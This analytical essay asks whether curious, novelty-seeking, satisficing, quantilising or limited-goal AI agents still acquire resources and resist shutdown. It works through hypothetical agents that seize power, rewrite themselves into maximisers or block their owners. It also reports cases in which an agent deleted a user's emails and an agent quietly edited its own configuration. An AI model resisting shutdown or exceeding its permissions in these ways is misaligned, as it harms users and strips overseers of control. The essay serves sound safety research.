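*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018), the best-known large experiment on artificial curiosity, trained agents in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two robot tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. In most of the experiments, the agents' only reward was the error in their own predictions of what would happen next.

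Predicting every pixel worked badly, perhaps because small, irrelevant details accounted for much of the error. Burda and colleagues therefore had the agents predict a compact summary of each screen, written φ(x), and rewarded them by:

r_t = −log p(φ(x_{t+1}) | x_t, a_t)

In practice they used the squared difference between the predicted and actual summaries. They tried several ways of making the summaries, including a network with fixed random settings and one trained to work out which action the agent had just taken. Even with the random network, agents scored more points than agents acting at random in 70% of the Atari games, compared with 75% for agents using the trained network.

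The curious agents picked up skills that nobody had rewarded. One found 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, and a simulated ant learned something like walking. When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies grew so long that they broke the program running the game. But in a few games, including *Atlantis* and *IceHockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents often score points because game designers place new things where they want players to go.

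Burda and colleagues' treatment of death is the part of their work most relevant to instrumental convergence. Training programs normally signal to an agent when an episode has ended, and this can reveal how to play. In some games, an agent whose only reward is one point for every moment it stays alive will achieve a high score. They removed the signal and let the agent's expected rewards continue past the end of each game. Dying then had no penalty, and in their words was "to be avoided only if it is boring".

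The agents learned to avoid dying, although nobody had told them to, because staying alive led to more surprises. Death returned them to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, losing the last life replaced a complicated pattern of remaining bricks with the familiar complete wall.

This is a real case of a novelty goal producing self-preservation, and it fits Arbital's suggestion that trial and error can reinforce a useful habit without any insight. However, death in these games is a restart, after which the agent continues to learn and collect rewards. If a game had shown it something new each time it died, it would have had a reason to die often. Permanent destruction would end all its rewards, which gives a planning agent a stronger reason to avoid it. But an agent can't learn to avoid permanent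 destruction by trial and error, because it can't learn anything after being destroyed.

Burda and colleagues also built the noisy television. An agent had to get through a nine-room maze to a reward in the room furthest from its start. Agents rewarded only for reaching that room never found it, but agents that were also rewarded for curiosity usually did. The experimenters then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently after long training. Nothing in the maze threatened the television or its power supply, so the experiment didn't test whether the agents would have defended them.

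Herrmann and Schmidhuber review several later rewards designed to fade once there is nothing left to learn. One method trains a group of models and rewards the agent for finding things on which their predictions differ. This helps with the television because the models can all learn that the next picture is unpredictable, after which their predictions match. Another uses a large language model to predict what people would find interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that this is enough for an AI, which may learn from different things than people do.

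They also point out that information gain and compression progress measure learning only after it has happened, but an agent has to decide in advance where to direct its effort. In their mathematical model, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one, and experiments on three simple kinds of program showed the same trend. An agent guided by this would soon leave a noisy television, which never yields a breakthrough. It might stay with Yudkowsky's device, though, because it wouldn't have to wait long for each new key.

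Their model also gives the agent a reason to want computing power. For any fixed set of data, the shortest description the agent can find never gets longer with more computing time, and sometimes it suddenly gets much shorter. More computing can therefore produce compression progress from data the agent already has, until the agent finds the shortest possible description. After that, it needs new data.

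## Are novelty seekers exempt because they lack fixed aims or find people interesting?

An agent that plans for novelty usually has reasons to survive, gather energy and improve its computers. Some people still think novelty seekers are exempt from the argument for instrumental convergence, or at least harmless. One argument is that the best novelty seekers have no fixed aim that survival or resources could serve. Another is that a curious AI would protect people because it would find them interesting.

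### A search with no objective

Lehman and Stanley's *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) presents novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm. Such algorithms test a population of programs, copy the ones with the best scores, change the copies at random and test them. Normally the score measures progress towards an objective. Lehman and Stanley think this can lead a search into dead ends. They compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To get out, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

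Novelty search leaves the objective out of the score:

1. It runs each program and records a description of what the program did.

2. It compares this behaviour with the current population and with an archive of earlier behaviours that were very new when they first appeared.

3. It scores the behaviour x by its average distance from the k most similar behaviours, μ₁ to μ_k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

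4. It adds x to the archive if the score is above a set threshold, and breeds the next programs from the highest scorers.

For example, suppose k is 2 and earlier robots stopped 1, 2 and 3 metres along a corridor. A robot that stops at 2.5 metres scores 0.5, while one that stops at 9 metres scores 6.5. The exit's location doesn't affect either score.

Lehman and Stanley tested the algorithm on simulated robots in mazes, describing each robot's behaviour by where it finished. For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary method with a score for finishing close to the exit, and again with random scores. The mazes had dead ends near the exit, so a robot often had to move away from the exit before reaching it.

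| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to the exit | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not reported |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average and the closeness score needed 56,334. In the hard maze, aiming for the exit worked no better than choosing at random. But novelty search lost nearly all its advantage when the robots could leave the maze. It succeeded five times and the closeness score twice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The robots could now finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty space in slightly different directions, without learning anything about the maze.

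### Would novelty seekers outcompete agents with stable goals?

In another chapter, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley argue that the more ambitious an objective is, the less it helps in choosing the next step. One critic of instrumental convergence goes much further, arguing from their work that if searches without consistent preferences do better by chasing novelty, they should outcompete agents that maximise expected utility and protect their goals. On this view, the usual argument that agents will seek survival and resources would describe the agents that are outcompeted.

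Seeking novelty doesn't require inconsistent preferences, though. A place scores less once robots have finished near it, so novelty search may favour the left side of a maze today and the right side tomorrow. A tourist who wants to see as many cities as possible does the same. On Monday she would rather go to Chicago than Memphis, and once she has seen Chicago she would rather go to Memphis. But she has ranked whole trips in the same way throughout, by the number of cities they include. (A forgetful tourist might really go in circles. Lehman and Stanley tried an archive that kept only 250 behaviours and overwrote the oldest, which could cause some backtracking, but novelty search still solved the hard maze in all 40 runs.)

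Exploration is also useful to agents with other goals. Suppose an agent wants only to get a robot to the exit of the hard maze, and it knows Lehman and Stanley's results. It can expect to succeed about 97.5% of the time with novelty search and 7.5% of the time by rewarding closeness to the exit, so as a maximiser it will choose novelty search. Lehman and Stanley likewise wanted a robot that could solve the maze, and they checked every robot against the exit to know when to stop. Any evidence that aimless search finds more is therefore a reason for an agent with a goal to use it.

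The experiment also doesn't include an agent that plans. Neither method in the maze predicts which changes to a program will help. Scoring by closeness to the exit fails because it penalises moves that lose ground now but lead to a later gain, whereas a planner with a map would walk away from the exit if the route required it. The results are good evidence against one short-sighted way of pursuing an objective, but they are little evidence about agents that can look ahead.

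The critic accepts that the maze experiment doesn't test planning, but replies that real agents have limited computing power, and that planning and removing every inconsistency from one's preferences both use a lot of it. Bacteria and people have done well without removing every inconsistency, although a clever bookmaker could exploit them. The critic also doubts that an agent with a goal could keep using aimless search as a tool. If the search produced everything of value, competition might favour systems that had dropped the goal. A novelty-driven search for better novelty-search methods might also beat a goal-directed one.

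That is possible, and it would be a serious problem for the claim that successful agents must be consistent maximisers, but less of a problem for instrumental convergence. Bacteria swim towards food, and people lock their doors and save money, though neither has perfectly consistent preferences. The appeal to competition also makes survival relevant, because a novelty-driven system that lost its computers to a rival would stop finding new things. Competition would therefore tend to leave the systems that kept theirs.

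Novelty search scores a program only on where a simulated robot finishes, so no program can gain by keeping the real computer switched on. But the search can reward useful habits, as the curiosity reward did in Burda and colleagues' games. In the closed maze, robots that learn to avoid walls can reach places where none has finished before. Lehman and Stanley also evolved a two-legged robot, which at first could do something new just by falling over in a different way. Once the search had exhausted the easy ways of falling, the robot had to stay upright to do anything new.

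### When an aimless search produces agents with aims

A search with no objective may still produce agents that have one. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss open-ended search, which aims to keep producing new things indefinitely, as biological evolution has. They distinguish between what the designers hope for, what the search rewards and what the resulting agents try to do. Evolution, which Tegmark also uses as an example, rewarded reproduction but produced people who want justice, knowledge and art as well.

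Ecoffet and colleagues see benefits in this, arguing that nearly everything of moral worth in human life comes from people going beyond what evolution rewarded. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could understand that its goal was trivial and still pursue it. They say AI safety research has mostly assumed agents tied to a particular objective like this, whereas the designers of an open-ended search may want its agents to go beyond what the search rewards.

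This weakens the prediction that every capable agent will preserve its goal, but it weakens the prediction that agents will seek resources much less. People have outgrown reproduction as an aim and still need food, land and money to pursue other aims. There is also no guarantee that an AI that outgrew its original incentives would come to care about people. Ecoffet and colleagues treat that as an open question, and suggest the answer may partly depend on whether there are objective moral truths that a rational agent could discover.

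Ecoffet and colleagues give examples of both successful and failed attempts to steer evolution. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia damaged its wildlife without controlling the pests they were meant to eat. The researchers propose running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random choices to see how far they diverge. They also suggest testing whether novelty search can find as many behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes a robot into a wall.

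Sheth, Wehner and colleagues develop these concerns in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2025). They call a system open-ended if its products are novel and learnable to an observer. The products are novel if an observer who stops learning today will always find some later ones harder to predict than earlier ones, and learnable if an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. A television that shows random pictures fails both conditions, because its next picture is always equally unpredictable. Since this definition covers only what a system produces, and not why, an open-ended system may still have a fixed goal. For example, a diamond maximiser that kept inventing better factories could be open-ended.

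Sheth and colleagues see the lack of a fixed objective as a source of danger. If people know what reward a system maximises, they can at least expect it to do things that bring high reward. Without that knowledge, testing the safety of today's products may do little to show whether next year's will be safe. Sheth and colleagues also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must worsen the third. They support this with examples rather than a proof, and better oversight methods might improve all three at once.

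Their examples come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's behalf. In one reported case, an agent deleted a user's emails after its memory filled up and the software discarded an instruction to ask first. The agent was still pursuing its task, so it had lost a constraint rather than its aim. In another case, which is closer to a drifting goal, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither report shows an agent gathering resources for its own use, but they do suggest that a change in instructions doesn't make an agent safer.

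Some agents that seem to have no fixed aim may have one at a higher level. Schmidhuber (2024), in *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*, compares his curious AIs to babies that invent their own experiments, and says AIs without the freedom to set their own goals won't become as smart. But the 1990 design he describes rewards one neural network for the errors a second network makes in predicting the results of the first network's outputs. The first network maximises the same quantity even as its experiments change. An agent of this type that could plan would therefore still have the usual reasons to survive.

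### Would a curious AI keep people because they are interesting?

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in 2023, he proposed making a "maximally curious" AI that tries to understand the universe. He thought it would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He also said that Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars, and that curiosity avoids the question of whose morality to program into an AI. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes and replies to these statements in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023).

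On the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode, Schmidhuber predicts that advanced AIs will at first be fascinated by life and by their origins in human civilisation, but will lose interest once they understand them, as people do. According to the summary of another interview, *Jurgen Schmidhuber on Humans co-existing with AIs*, he thinks AI scientists will want to protect life but will be more interested in other AIs and in expanding into space.

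In his 2024 talk, he predicts that curious AIs will go wherever there is most matter and energy, to build more and bigger AIs. This is the usual prediction of instrumental convergence. He thinks people benefit because nearly all of that matter is in outer space rather than in the "tiny biosphere".

The best case for a curious AI leaving people alone starts with the fact that people are complicated and keep making new things. They would also be hard to bring back if the AI killed them and later discovered that it had more to learn. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that a new object can help a system compress what it already knows. An AI trained on human writing has a large record of what people did and thought, and living people could help it make sense of that record. Earth has only about 1/333,000 of the Sun's mass, so a spacefaring AI would lose very little by leaving it alone.

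Even so, people can be interesting without their present way of life being the most interesting use of the matter and energy they need. Suppose a maximiser could gain 100 units of knowledge a century by leaving Earth as it is, 150 by turning Earth into telescopes and computers, and 50 million from the rest of space in either case. Leaving Earth alone would lose it 50 units, about a millionth of the total, and its goal gives it no reason to accept even that small a loss. If people yielded 200 units instead of 100, it would leave Earth alone. The choice depends on how people compare with other uses of the same planet, not on the size of the universe.

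If Anyone Builds It's *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to a book about superintelligence, makes a similar objection to xAI's plan, arguing that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truths. Alexander suggests that it might be more efficient for the AI to dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. The AI might also find intelligent lizard-people more interesting. He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but their curiosity seldom benefits the flies.

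A novelty seeker's interest in people can also run out. Suppose people yield 1,000 units of novelty in the first century and half as much in each century after that, while the best other use of Earth would always yield ten per century. The AI would do best to keep people for seven centuries and then replace them, since they would yield only about eight units in the eighth. If human culture kept producing things that the AI couldn't predict, the yield might never fall below ten. But the better the AI understood people, the harder it would be for them to surprise it, and Schmidhuber himself expects such an AI's interest to fade.

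The answer also depends on what counts as interesting. Random noise is a familiar problem. Alexander gives another example, an AI that wants to know the location of every atom in the solar system and destroys the solar system because an empty one is easier to know completely. An AI that scored discoveries over its whole history would have no reason to do this. But this protection depends on choosing the right measure, and Musk proposed curiosity partly to avoid having to write down the right values.

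### Keeping people alive and leaving them free

Even an AI that needed people for its research might not let them live as they wish. It would have several ways to study them:

| What the AI keeps | What it can learn | What this means for people |
|---|---|---|
| Scans and records | How people were built and what they remembered | Nobody is alive |
| A small captive group | How living people respond to experiments | A few are alive, but not free |
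| Everyone, under its control | How whole societies respond to experiments | Everyone is alive, but not free |
| Everyone, without interference | What people do when left alone | Everyone is alive and free |

Only the last arrangement fits the future Musk described, in which there is plenty for everyone. A curious AI has a reason to choose it, because people behave differently in captivity, and an AI that wants to know what free people do has to leave some of them free. But it doesn't have to free everyone. Alexander imagines it letting half of humanity flourish and making the other half suffer, to compare them. He adds that scientists sometimes keep rats in excellent conditions and then return to experiments that kill them.

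Experiments also have an advantage over observation. If an AI wants to know whether famine causes war, it can wait for famines and try to separate their effects from everything else happening at the time, or it can cause famines in randomly chosen places. Causing them would give clearer results. A curious AI would have a reason not to do this only if the damage would later deprive it of more knowledge than it gained, for example by destroying a culture it hadn't finished studying.

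Schmidhuber seems to recognise that curiosity needs something else to restrain it. In The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, he compares teaching an AI to raising a child. Adults let children explore, but punish them for burning ants with a lens, and the children gradually adopt their parents' values. In this comparison, learned values protect the ants from the child's curiosity. He adds that nobody can prove the children will always do the right thing, especially if they are smarter than their parents.

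Free people could also switch the AI off, change its goal or build a rival. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the AI would have a reason to prevent this, even if it left people free to write poetry and choose their own governments. Alexander therefore prefers an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, and could tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people.

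## Does the argument apply to goals that do not ask for a maximum?

"Make one diamond" requires much less than "maximise the amount of diamond". A small laboratory could do it, and a second diamond would add nothing. Many human requests are limited in the same way. If such goals give an agent no reason to gather resources or resist shutdown, the argument for instrumental convergence applies to far fewer agents than the paperclip example suggests.

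Designers could limit an agent in several ways. They could ask for one diamond instead of many, or count only what happens before a deadline. They could have the agent accept a good plan instead of looking for the best one, or subtract points for side effects. They could also leave gaps in its preferences, so that it ranks only some outcomes against each other. An agent can have any of these limits without the others, and they affect different parts of the argument.

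### A small target and a high standard of certainty

Suppose the agent's utility is 1 if it has made at least one diamond by the end of the month, and 0 if it hasn't. The expected utility of a plan π is then simply its chance of success:

EU(π) = 1 × P(success | π) + 0 × P(failure | π) = P(success | π)

If each furnace has a one in ten chance of failing, independently of the others, one furnace gives a 0.9 chance of at least one diamond, two give 0.99, three give 0.999 and four give 0.9999. Each furnace adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain is never zero, so a maximiser always prefers one more, even though the goal is only one diamond. If the fourth furnace costs as much as a hospital, the agent still buys it, because its utility depends only on success. Real furnaces would share some risks, such as a power cut or a decision by the owners to end the project, so the agent might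 do better to secure its electricity or stop the owners from interfering than to buy a fifth furnace.

An agent may keep working after it reaches its target. Bostrom later discussed an AI that has to make at least a million paperclips. Even after making them, it can't be certain that it has, because its sensors or memory may be faulty, so it has a reason to make a few more. If it has to make exactly a million, extra clips would miss the target, but it has a reason to recount them and build better counting instruments. A fixed number changes what the agent does with its resources but doesn't limit how many it can use.

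Arbital's button-presser only has to keep a button pressed, but it still needs fortifications, energy stores and a way to make repairs for as long as it does so. If it were asked to keep the button pressed for just one minute, it would no longer need to prepare for a longer period, but it would still have a reason to make success more certain. "Make one diamond" is also ambiguous about time. It may mean that a diamond has to exist at some point or that it has to go on existing, and an agent with the second goal could guard a single stone forever.

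A limited target makes some drastic plans less attractive. If four furnaces already give a 0.9999 chance of success, seizing the power grid is a better plan only if its chance of success is higher than that. A diamond maximiser might accept a 50% chance of losing everything if success would bring a planet's worth of carbon, but the one-diamond agent would not. This protects people from an agent that might lose a fight with them, but not from one that is almost certain to win.

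### Accepting a plan that is good enough

A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected result reaches a set level. With a threshold of 0.99, it accepts either three furnaces or four, and has no reason to pay for the fourth. But the threshold doesn't rule out buying 400 furnaces or seizing the power grid. Which acceptable plan the agent chooses depends on how it searches. If it starts with the cheapest plans, it will buy two furnaces and stop. If it considers plans in a random order, it may find a strange one first and accept it.

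Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer which can rewrite its own program has an easy way to reach its threshold. His argument starts from an inequality:

E(U | a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U | a satisficer of U exists)

A satisficer sometimes passes up the best option, so a maximiser should do at least as well unless others punish it for being a maximiser. A satisficer with a complicated task might therefore find that the simplest way to complete it is to become a maximiser. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless designers ban every variant of this self-modification.

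A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer has to rewrite itself. Sally wants an expected result of nine paperclips. She appears on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses them. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she can expect only (8 + 9) / 2 = 8.5. To reach her target, she has to become a maximiser before the toss, because she would then hold out for ten and could expect (8 + 10) / 2 = 9.

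Sally's problem arises partly because she judges each choice separately. If she could choose her whole strategy before the toss, she could plan to refuse the nine clips without rewriting anything. In this game, though, she would then act just as a maximiser would.

Her problem also depends on where the limit is. Suppose ten clips are worth no more to her than nine, so that her utility is min(clips, 9). She can then expect 8.5 whether or not she holds out, and gains nothing by becoming a maximiser of clips. But she is then already maximising a utility function with a ceiling. Armstrong notes that such an agent would obsessively count the clips it already had, so the ceiling brings back the problem with the fourth furnace.

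Putting the limit on expected clips also allows an agent to take extreme risks. One chance in 10^100 of getting 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten clips. A satisficer with a threshold of nine could accept this gamble, though it would almost certainly end up with no clips. An agent that maximises min(clips, 9) would much rather have nine clips for certain.

Armstrong's argument is weakest where a modest plan already reaches the threshold, because becoming a maximiser is then only one of many acceptable options. Commenters on his article suggested two others that fit the definition of a satisficer. The agent might make a modest request that people would readily grant, because trying to take over the world would arouse opposition. Or it might build a helper that maximised, and the helper might go on gathering resources long after the satisficer had reached its threshold. Some theorems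 about most goals also cover satisficers, but they don't settle what a particular satisficer will do. Requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold again doesn't help either. One reply pointed out that the agent could meet this requirement by blinding itself or turning itself off once it had reached the threshold, so that it could receive no bad news.

### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

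Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantiliser, an agent whose choice among good plans is less open. She wrote it up for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of her work, describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximiser. A quantiliser works in three steps.

1. The designers specify a base distribution γ, which gives each action a probability. This might be the probability that a person would take that action.

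2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility.

3. It takes the top fraction q of the distribution and picks an action from it at random, in proportion to γ.

Suppose there are 1,000 plans for making a diamond, and an ordinary person is equally likely to try any of them. The most reliable plan diverts a whole town's electricity. A person would choose that plan one time in 1,000, and a maximiser would choose it every time. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 picks at random from the ten most reliable plans, so it would choose that plan one time in ten.

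The example illustrates a general bound. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantiliser takes action a. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under γ, so the agent divides by q to make their probabilities add up to 1. An action in the top fraction therefore has Q(a) = γ(a) / q, and any other action has Q(a) = 0. (If an action lies across the cut-off, only part of its probability counts.) Hence, for every action:

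Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the cost of an action in terms of something that the designers left out of the utility function. It can be any cost, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a)

With q = 0.01, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 100 times that of acting according to the base distribution. If one ordinary action in a million is a disaster, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's actions will be. The method's main attraction is that the designers don't have to know which actions are disasters. According to MIRI, Taylor also shows that no strategy with the same limit on expected harm does better.

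Quantilising makes extraordinary means less likely, and has less effect on ordinary ones. Few people respond to a request for a diamond by seizing a power grid or building a maximiser, so a quantiliser will rarely do so either. But if 5% of ordinary plans include buying a second furnace, and these are the most reliable plans, then every plan in the top 1% will include one. The agent will still acquire resources, but on a scale that is normal for people.

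The guarantee depends on the base distribution. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post about the method, notes that there is no bound on the harm from a strategy that includes an action to which the base distribution gives zero probability, because any multiple of zero is still zero. A tighter bound can also make a quantiliser less useful. If only one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will almost always pick a plan that fails. Reducing q to one in a billion would solve this, but would raise the bound to a billion times the harm expected from an ordinary plan.

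The bound also weakens when a quantiliser makes repeated choices, and MIRI reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose a takeover needs three unusual steps in a row, and a person would take each one time in 1,000. A person would complete all three one time in a billion. A quantiliser that chose each step separately could take each one time in ten and complete the takeover one time in 1,000, which is a million times as often as a person. Choosing a single plan for the whole period would keep that factor at 100, but the designers would need a base distribution of whole plans.

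### Charging for side effects

A penalty on side effects changes the utility function itself. If I(π) measures the expected side effects of a plan and λ is the price of each unit, the agent maximises:

Value(π) = EU(π) − λ × I(π)

Even a small penalty for side effects can be enough to limit how many furnaces the one-diamond agent uses. Suppose success is worth 1,000 units and each furnace's side effects subtract one unit. Before this penalty, the first furnace adds 900 units of expected value, the second 90, the third 9 and the fourth 0.9. The agent stops after three because the fourth would subtract more than it adds.

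The same kind of penalty may not restrain an agent whose goal has no limit. Suppose the agent gains 1,000 units for each tonne of diamond and loses 900 for the side effects of making it. It comes out 100 units ahead on every tonne, so it keeps making more. If it lost 1,100 units per tonne instead, it would make no diamond. This is why Arbital's exemption requires a bounded goal as well as a penalty. An agent with both would probably acquire only the minimum it needed for its task.

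This depends on a measure of side effects that the agent can't get around. Arbital calls the general difficulty the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. When designers penalise one harmful plan, the agent may switch to the most similar plan that they forgot to penalise. For example, an agent that gains utility from having an off-switch might build other agents that have none. A furnace operator penalised for its own electricity use might hire a contractor who uses just as much.

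"Side effect" is also a vague term. Making a diamond uses power, warms a building and perhaps lowers the price of diamonds slightly, and designers have to decide which changes count as side effects. If resisting the owners doesn't count, the agent still has a reason to stop them from switching it off before the diamond is ready.

### Deadlines and the scope of a goal

A deadline limits an agent in a different way, by making slow preparations useless. Suppose a new plant takes time h to build and then makes diamond k times as fast as the agent can without it. The agent makes nothing during construction, and it only cares how much diamond exists at time T. Building the plant is worthwhile if:

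k × (T − h) > T, which means T > kh / (k − 1)

If the plant takes ten years and is 100 times as fast, T has to be at least about 10.1 years. An agent with a one-year horizon wouldn't start. But if it could get the same advantage in an hour by renting existing machines, a two-hour horizon would be long enough. A deadline therefore restrains an agent less as the agent gets faster. The deadline also removes any reason to care about what happens afterwards, so the agent might run its machines until they break or borrow money it can't repay.

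The AI researcher Richard Ngo and his co-authors tie power-seeking to broadly scoped goals, meaning goals that cover long periods, large scales, a wide range of tasks or unfamiliar situations. A goal can be broad in one of these respects and narrow in another:

| Goal | Time | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Make one diamond by noon | Short | Small |
| Make as much diamond as possible by noon | Short | Large |
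| Keep one diamond safe for ever | Long | Small |
| Make one diamond every day for ever | Long | Small each day, but without limit in total |

The broader an agent's goal is, the more it gains from money, computing power and influence, because these can be used for almost any purpose. An agent that has to make one diamond needs carbon and a furnace, and a large sum of money would be useful mainly for buying them. An agent that has to supply whatever materials its customers ask for over the next 20 years doesn't yet know what it will need, so it has more use for resources that serve many purposes.

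The way people pursue narrow goals is weak evidence of how an agent with only one goal would behave. A baker who has promised someone a cake doesn't buy a power station to be sure of delivering it, but the baker also wants to save money, keep friends and get home in time for dinner. An agent that wants nothing except the cake would not have these other reasons for restraint.

### Projects with no best stopping point

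Perhaps the baker isn't maximising anything. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) argue that most human projects are vague, meaning that no definite moment completes them. They also argue that people can pursue such projects rationally without ranking every action by expected utility.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's main case is a puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn. A woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. Each time she turns up the dial, she receives $100,000, and the pain increases so little that she can barely notice it, if at all. She can never turn the dial back down. Each step seems worth taking, but if she takes all of them she will be in agony and would gladly return the money. They think the puzzle arises because she has two vague projects, making enough money and living a life relatively free of pain.

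On their account, a vague project gives an agent one requirement and a set of permissions. The agent has to do enough over the whole period to complete the project. At particular moments, the agent may work on the project even though something else would be preferable if that moment stood alone. Someone writing a book may put down the newspaper on a Sunday afternoon and go back to work, even though reading one more article wouldn't have prevented the book unless they did so every time. Buying milk on the way home is different, because if there are seven shops on the route and you have passed six of them, you have to stop at the seventh.

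An agent that treated "build up a decent collection of diamonds" as a vague project would still need carbon, electricity and time. Tenenbaum and Raffman call the actions that serve such a project "general means". The agent has to take enough of them, but no single one is necessary. It would therefore have a reason to avoid permanent shutdown early in the project, and to acquire some resources. But it wouldn't have to acquire more just to make the collection slightly better. Similarly, a writer who finishes an acceptable book isn't irrational just because they could have written a better one.

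However, permission to stop doesn't give an agent a reason to stop. Tenenbaum and Raffman's writer has to finish the book without unduly compromising other projects, and those projects are much of what limits the effort spent on the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman themselves say that, without the pain, the woman in the puzzle would have to go on accepting money indefinitely. An agent whose only project was its diamond collection would have nothing to compromise, so the theory would allow it to continue.

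Philosophers also dispute whether vague projects need a special theory. Elson (2015), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that they don't. He starts with an exact task, in which John has ten hours to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path. A cairn takes exactly 15 stones and is worth 200 units to him. Moving each stone takes half an hour, during which he misses a television episode worth four units to him. John should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, for a total of 200 − 60 = 140 units. If "cairn" is vague, some stone still turns the pile into a cairn, but which one is unknowable or indeterminate. Elson thinks this is a practical form of the familiar paradox of vague words, and not a reason to give up maximising.

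John stops at 15 stones because moving each further stone has some downside for him. If it had none, and he wasn't sure how many stones made a cairn, he would have no reason to stop there. So Elson's example suggests that the agent shows restraint because he also cares about something else, as in Tenenbaum and Raffman's theory.

Elson also distinguishes two kinds of desire. A binary desire, such as the desire for a cairn, is either satisfied or not. An essentially comparative desire is for more of something rather than less, and no amount is enough. If there is no longer time to build a cairn, John's desire for one gives him no reason to do anything. An agent that knew it could no longer make its one diamond would likewise have no reason to survive for that goal, whereas a diamond maximiser would still try to save what it could.

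A blog post, *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), argues that most supposedly vague projects are really comparative. Someone writing a book wants each improvement in it and each reduction in the time it takes, and trades one against the other rather than aiming for a blurred level of adequacy. A cynical author might want the book to be only good enough to earn a promotion, but that aim isn't vague either. One possible exception in the post is a child on a first flight who wants to be inside a cloud, because it may be vague whether the plane was ever fully inside one.

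If this is right, "a decent collection of diamonds" may be shorthand for "the better the collection, and the less it costs, the better". An agent with the longer version as its goal would have a reason to keep improving the collection as long as the improvements were worth their cost. The word "decent" would limit the agent only if its actual goal included a point beyond which improvements no longer mattered.

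A more common answer to Quinn's puzzle is to choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that someone who planned to stop at setting 25 but stopped at 26 has done nothing irrational if 26 is also acceptable. White (2017) considers both this approach and theirs incomplete. A fixed stopping point may be useful to an AI's designers even if rationality doesn't require one. An agent told to stop after 25 diamonds has less to decide than one told to stop when it has enough, although it still has to be satisfied that it has counted correctly.

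### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has proposed a limit that applies specifically to survival. His proposed agent prefers more diamonds to fewer when it compares two futures in which it runs for the same length of time. If it runs longer in one future than in the other, it has no preference between them, so its preferences are incomplete.

The agent prefers a one-day life with four diamonds to a one-day life with three, but has no preference between either of these and a ten-day life with 30. As with the smooth cone of sand and the rippled dune, this lack of preference isn't indifference. If the agent were indifferent between the three-diamond life and the ten-day life, it would prefer the four-diamond life to the ten-day life.

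Now suppose the owners may switch the agent off after one day, and it can give up one diamond to make this less likely:

| Choice | Diamonds if it runs for one day | Diamonds if it runs for ten days | Chance of running for ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | 30 | 50% |
| Pay to prevent shutdown | 2 | 29 | 90% |

A maximiser would accept the trade, because it raises its expected number of diamonds from 16.5 to 26.3. Thornley's agent compares the futures separately for each length of life. The trade leaves it with fewer diamonds whether its life is short or long, and it doesn't count the better chance of a long life in the trade's favour. It therefore has a reason to refuse, even though it wants as many diamonds as possible within a life of any given length.

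This elegantly removes the agent's incentive to give anything up in order to survive, but not its incentive to acquire resources. If stealing electricity would give the agent five diamonds instead of three in a short life, and 50 instead of 30 in a long one, it prefers to steal. It might also resist shutdown by accident, if the plan that yields the most diamonds for each length of life happens to disable the off-switch. And if the agent can resist without giving anything up, it has no preference between resisting and submitting, so it could do either.

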